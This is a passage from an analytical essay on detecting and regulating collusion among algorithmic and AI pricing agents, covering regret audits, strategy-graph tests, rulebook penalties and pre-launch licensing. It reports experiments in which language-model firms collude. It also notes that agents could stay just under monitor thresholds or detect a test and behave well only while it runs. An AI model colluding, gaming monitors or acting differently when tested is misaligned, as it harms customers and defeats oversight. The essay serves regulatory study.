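For each round, the auditor needs the price, the sales, and the probability the program gave to each possible price, but it never sees the code. It uses the probabilities to estimate what other prices would have earned. If a seller charges 0.50 in only 1% of rounds, for example, the auditor counts each of those rounds a hundred times.

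This takes a great deal of data. Suppose the seller has ten possible prices up to 1 and uses each at least 1% of the time, for example by picking a price at random in a tenth of all rounds. By the theorem of Hartline and colleagues, 1.9 trillion rounds are then enough to detect a regret of 0.006 with 95% confidence. Using each price at least 5% of the time reduces this to 81 billion, but the seller would then be picking at random half the time. These are worst-case guarantees, and less data may be enough in practice. Even so, the method suits busy online markets much better than markets for hotel rooms or cement.

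In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) let sellers leave some prices untried. The auditor assumes the worst case, that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as at the next lower price it did use. A seller with too little evidence fails the audit because the burden of proof is on the seller.

The last column of the table shows a more serious weakness, which is that an auditor who doesn't know a seller's true cost has to accept any plausible one. If seller 1's product cost 0.3 to make, 0.60 would be its best price and its regret would be zero. In a simulation by Hartline and colleagues, two learning programs mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 using its true cost, but only 0.003 using a cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would pass if the regulator thought a cost of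 0.3 was possible. The paper's remedy is to investigate what the product really costs to make, which adds back some of the expense the audit was meant to avoid.

The audit also can't distinguish the two deals, because keeping to either one gives a regret of 1. A seller that keeps its price high gets 2 when it could have got 3 by undercutting, and a firm that pays for the security measure gets 2 when it could have got 3 by letting the other firm pay. The audit is useful only because somebody has decided in advance to apply it to prices and not to security spending.

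The auditor should also count only profits from sales. If two sellers have each locked up a deposit of 1.5, which a seller loses by cutting its price, each would get 2 by keeping the price high and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 by cutting it. An auditor that counted the lost deposit would therefore find no regret in a textbook cartel.

### High prices without a threat

Economists often define collusion as rivals keeping prices high because each threatens to punish the other for cutting them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can rise even if neither program contains a threat.

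In a simple example, customers will pay up to 1 and always buy from the cheaper of two sellers. Production costs nothing, so competition should push the price close to zero. Seller A installs a program that learns which price earns the most. Seller B ignores A and tosses a coin, charging 1 on heads and 0.49 on tails.

A's program has two sensible choices. It can charge 0.48, always make the sale and earn 0.48, or it can charge 0.99, make the sale only when B charges 1, and earn 0.495 on average. It learns to charge 0.99 because that earns more. B makes the sale whenever it charges 0.49, so B earns 0.245 on average, and customers pay an average of 0.74. B could take every sale for a while by charging 0.98, but A's program would soon learn to undercut that price.

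Someone reading the two programs would find no punishment in either. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that something similar happens whenever the first seller uses any of a broad class of good learning programs and the second does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. In their numerical results, prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to cover such cases.

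Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this isn't collusion, because only one seller is misbehaving. A's program does what any good pricing program would do when demand looks steady. The regret audit supports this conclusion. A passes, but B fails badly, with a regret of about 0.74, because it earns 0.245 when it could have earned 0.98 by charging just less than A.

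Hartline is right about who is to blame, but customers still pay 0.74. The audit therefore has to cover every seller, including those that set prices by hand. Hartline accepts this and admits that regulators may struggle to distinguish a manipulator from a seller that is bad at pricing. Regulating both would probably keep prices competitive, but it would also make bad pricing an offence, which seems harsh on a small shop that rarely updates its prices.

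### Reading the code

One clear advantage of code inspection is that it can reveal what a deal is about. "Charge the high price if the other program will" and "install the security measure if the other program will" have the same structure, but anyone who can read the code can tell them apart. An inspector could also look for clauses that depend on a rival's program, then ask what each one does for customers.

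No general test can reliably tell harmful agreements from useful ones for every program. Suppose a checker could read any program and correctly predict whether it will ever charge the high price. A seller could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the checker predicts a high price, the program charges the low price forever, and if not, it charges the high price, so the checker is wrong either way. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936, and Henry Rice later extended it to almost any question about what programs do, as opposed to what their text looks like.

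This rules out a perfect checker, but an imperfect one can still be useful. It can return "undecided" when it can't classify a program, and an auditor can then refuse that program. FairBot similarly defects against any program whose cooperation it can't prove.

A contract language can also leave out the features that make programs unpredictable. Bitcoin's scripting language has no loops, for example, so every script finishes. For pricing, a language might allow only a table that gives the next price for each pair of prices in the last round. With six possible prices, the table has 36 entries and a computer can check them all. If the rule could depend on the last ten rounds, the table would need about 3.7 quadrillion entries, so the language also has to limit how many past rounds a rule can use.

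Restricted languages suit deposits particularly well. Such a language could allow "return the deposit if the security scan passes" but provide no way to write "keep the deposit if the price falls". The auditor would still have to check where the contract gets its facts, because a contract that returns a deposit when an outside service reports "condition met" could be enforcing either deal.

Auditors can do much less with a large neural network, whose weights contain no readable clauses. Hartline and colleagues add that inspection needs expensive experts and could leak valuable secrets. Even readable code may not help if the program learned its strategy. Hartline's survey, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), gives the example of a simple learning program that discovered how to reward high prices and punish low ones. Its source code contains only the learning method, so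 an inspector would find no sign of intent to collude.

### Questioning the agent

An auditor who can't see how an agent works can still test what it would do. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) freeze two pricing programs, record what each would charge in every possible situation, and map where each situation leads.

Their simplest market has two sellers and three prices, and the programs remember only the last round, so there are nine possible situations. In their example of a competitive pair, all nine lead straight to both sellers charging the low price. In their collusive examples, a price cut leads first to low prices, as a punishment, and then back to the higher price. The other situations also lead back through the punishment, which makes it a bottleneck in the map.

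Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of learning programs in a market with fifteen prices. Three features of the maps, including the bottleneck, correlated with how collusive the profits were, at between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. Auditors could use these features to choose whom to investigate, but not to convict anyone, because even a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The method also misses punishments that never end. In the simple market, 27 of the 28 strategy pairs that it classifies as competitive contain a higher price protected by the threat of a permanent price war.

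The auditor doesn't need to know the sellers' costs, their customers or even which price is which. This protects trade secrets, but it also means the map can't show what the deal is about. Two firms that pay for security every month, and stop for a month if either fails to pay, would produce the same bottleneck as a cartel. The auditor also can't test a language model in every possible situation, because the model might respond to anything in its prompt.

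### Fines while the agents trade

Existing methods mostly detect collusion after it has started. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) criticizes audits for this and proposes building a penalty into the agent's own learning rule, so that training eliminates strategies based on threats. The penalty would help if deployers used it, but a deployer that profits from high prices has little reason to.

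Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, put the penalties outside the agent. They use a public rulebook, called a governance graph, that lists the standings a firm can have and what moves it between them. A firm starts in good standing and can then receive a warning, a fine and finally a suspension. It can regain good standing by behaving well for a few rounds.

The test used pairs of language models running two firms that made the same two products. The firms chose how much of each to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Models tend to divide this kind of market, with each firm taking one product. An ordinary program checked for signs of this, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing output together. A second program applied penalties of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

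The researchers compared the rulebook with two alternatives, no rules and a written instruction not to collude. They used three models, alone and in mixed pairs, and ran each condition 90 times. They scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written instruction | Rulebook with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
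| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written instruction made almost no difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The rulebook reduced the average score for every model and every pair, but the program had to intervene often, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times over the 90 runs.

These results probably overstate the program's success. The program penalised firms for dominating or specialising in a product, and the researchers used the same two behaviours to score collusion. The agents may therefore have learned to stop looking like a cartel without competing much harder. Lower profits suggest some real change, but part of the drop comes from the fines. The researchers acknowledge that agents could learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds.

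Specialising can also be sensible. In one example, a firm can make one product for $40 and the other for $50. The scoring allows for the specialisation that normal competition would produce, but the firms still receive notices to diversify, which could push them into making products they are bad at making.

Another experiment with fines had a much weaker result. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a language model acted as a "Warden" and fined the sellers as it saw fit. The share of a cartel's extra profit that the sellers captured fell only from 44% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error. The two experiments used different markets and models, but the size of the fines may explain much of the difference in results, since the Warden usually took only a few percent of profits.

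Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how large penalties must be. The chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss if caught, must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If a high price earns a seller an extra 2 and the chance of getting caught is one in four, the penalty must be at least 8.

Auditors can tell the two deals apart with a rulebook that spells out the difference. But a monitor that flags any firms acting together would also flag two firms that installed a security measure on the same day.

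### A licence before launch

*Collusion Risks* proposes that AI agents that reason in writing should have to pass a test before they make market decisions. The paper argues that the test has to examine behaviour because neither the deployer's instructions nor the agent's written reasoning reliably reveals collusion.

The paper doesn't design a full test, but it sets out some principles:

- The test questions should be secret and change often, so that developers can't train agents to pass them.
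- Examiners should judge agents by prices and profits, not by their explanations.
- Prices should be close to the competitive level. Low profit isn't enough, because an agent that charges far too much may earn little and still hurt customers.
- Agents should face many kinds of opponents, including copies of themselves.
- A certificate should cover a fixed set of instructions and lapse if the deployer changes them or retrains the model.

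The last principle could become expensive. If a shop needs a separate certificate for each of 1,000 products and changes its instructions every month, it will need 12,000 a year. A single certificate for all uses would be much cheaper but would prove less. An agent might also detect the test and behave well only while it lasts, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. The paper suggests looking inside the model for signs that it has detected the test, but this would require access to its weights.

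One objection is that human managers may lawfully follow each other's prices, so machines should be free to do the same. The paper answers that the law tolerates this because it is hard for people to sustain and hard for courts to prove, and that AI agents make it easier to sustain. This is partly right, but the petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard sustained it without AI, so the difference between AI agents and people is one of degree.

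Another objection is that existing law can adapt, since courts already infer agreements from indirect evidence. The paper replies that an AI agent may leave no evidence of intent, and that high prices alone don't prove collusion because they can have innocent causes. That is a good argument for some kind of behavioural test, but it doesn't show that every agent needs a licence in advance. It also seems premature to presume that all reasoning agents will collude, since GPT-5.4 followed instructions not to collude better than the paper's small model did.

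A licence for pricing needn't affect the security deal. A licence for "market decisions" in general would be a problem, because an examiner might penalise an agent for cooperating when it should. The paper also steers models towards competition by adjusting their internal activity. It tests this only on pricing, so it is unknown whether a model adjusted this way would still agree to share the cost of security.

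### Access, mistakes and the power to act

The methods differ in what the auditor has to see and in what is likely to go wrong:

| What the auditor examines | Access needed | Main cost | Exposure of trade secrets | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past prices | Prices, sales and the program's probabilities | Huge amounts of data | Sales records, but no code | A seller that prices badly |
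| Answers to questions | A frozen copy to question | Grows quickly with the number of situations | The agent's pricing rule | A useful deal with the same pattern |
| Code | The full program or contract | Expert time | Everything | A harmless reaction to a rival |
| Live behaviour | Public market data | Constant monitoring | Very little | A firm that specialises for good reasons |
| Tests before launch | The agent and its instructions | Repeated testing | Instructions, and perhaps weights | An agent that copes badly with artificial markets |

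Even a test with a low false alarm rate can flag more honest sellers than colluding ones, because most sellers are probably honest. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 sellers are colluding, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 180 colluders and 490 honest sellers, so nearly three quarters of those flagged are honest. A flag should therefore lead to an investigation before any fine.

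Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that auditing firms one at a time can also miss coordination between them, and that lawful and collusive bidding look alike in real auction data.

An auditor also needs the power to act on what it finds. Failing a regret audit shows that a seller could have earned more, but not that it agreed to anything, so it would not be enough to prove a conspiracy under American law. California's AB 325 doesn't change this, because it still requires a conspiracy or coercion. Hartline and colleagues would make failing the audit illegal in itself, which would require new legislation.

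Licensing would also need a new law and somebody to run it. An online marketplace could immediately require its sellers to follow a rulebook, and it already has the data. But a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale may not mind high prices. A public authority has better reasons to act, though usually less information. Delaware's draft law would help with this for its new companies by giving officials access to a signed record of what each agent did.

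### Showing the code to the auditor but not to rivals

Most of these proposals address only whether auditors can see a firm's code. The theory of program games suggests that it also matters whether rivals can see it. An authority could require sellers to show their pricing code to an auditor but forbid them to show it to each other. Nobody appears to have tried this, so the case for it rests on theory.

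If two sellers couldn't see each other's code, neither could any longer make a high price depend on a matching clause in the other's program. Players whose opponents can secretly swap programs have the same problem. The auditor could still look for such clauses and for deposits tied to prices.

Hiding the code would do little to stop sellers that have already decided to form a cartel, since they could exchange their code in secret. But that would be an ordinary conspiracy, with evidence for investigators to find.

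A blanket rule would also prevent useful deals. The two firms on the shared network would each lose the gain of 2 from reading each other's programs, unless they used deposits instead. A buyer and seller could no longer use programs that reveal their limits only to each other and split the difference. An agent built never to pay a ransom could no longer prove this to extortionists.

A rule that covers only pricing code and competitors would not apply to these deals. It would be easy to follow if the deployer uses separate programs for pricing and security, but harder if one language model does both.

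The auditor could then act as a go-between, reading both agents' programs and issuing each firm a short certificate, such as "the other agent will install the measure if yours does". An attestation could prove that the certified program is the one running, and the certificate would lapse if the program changed. Neither firm would learn anything else about the other's code. The auditor would refuse to certify promises about prices between competitors, because a cartel could use those certificates to assure its members that they won't undercut each other.

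This approach relies on programs simple enough to certify, so it would work for a short contract but not yet for a large language model on its own. It would also put many firms' secrets in one place and give whoever holds them a great deal of power. The auditor would also have to know which firms compete, because identical code can be useful or harmful depending on who receives the promise. A supplier's promise to hold a price at 100 until Friday is useful if made to a customer but harmful if made to a competing supplier.
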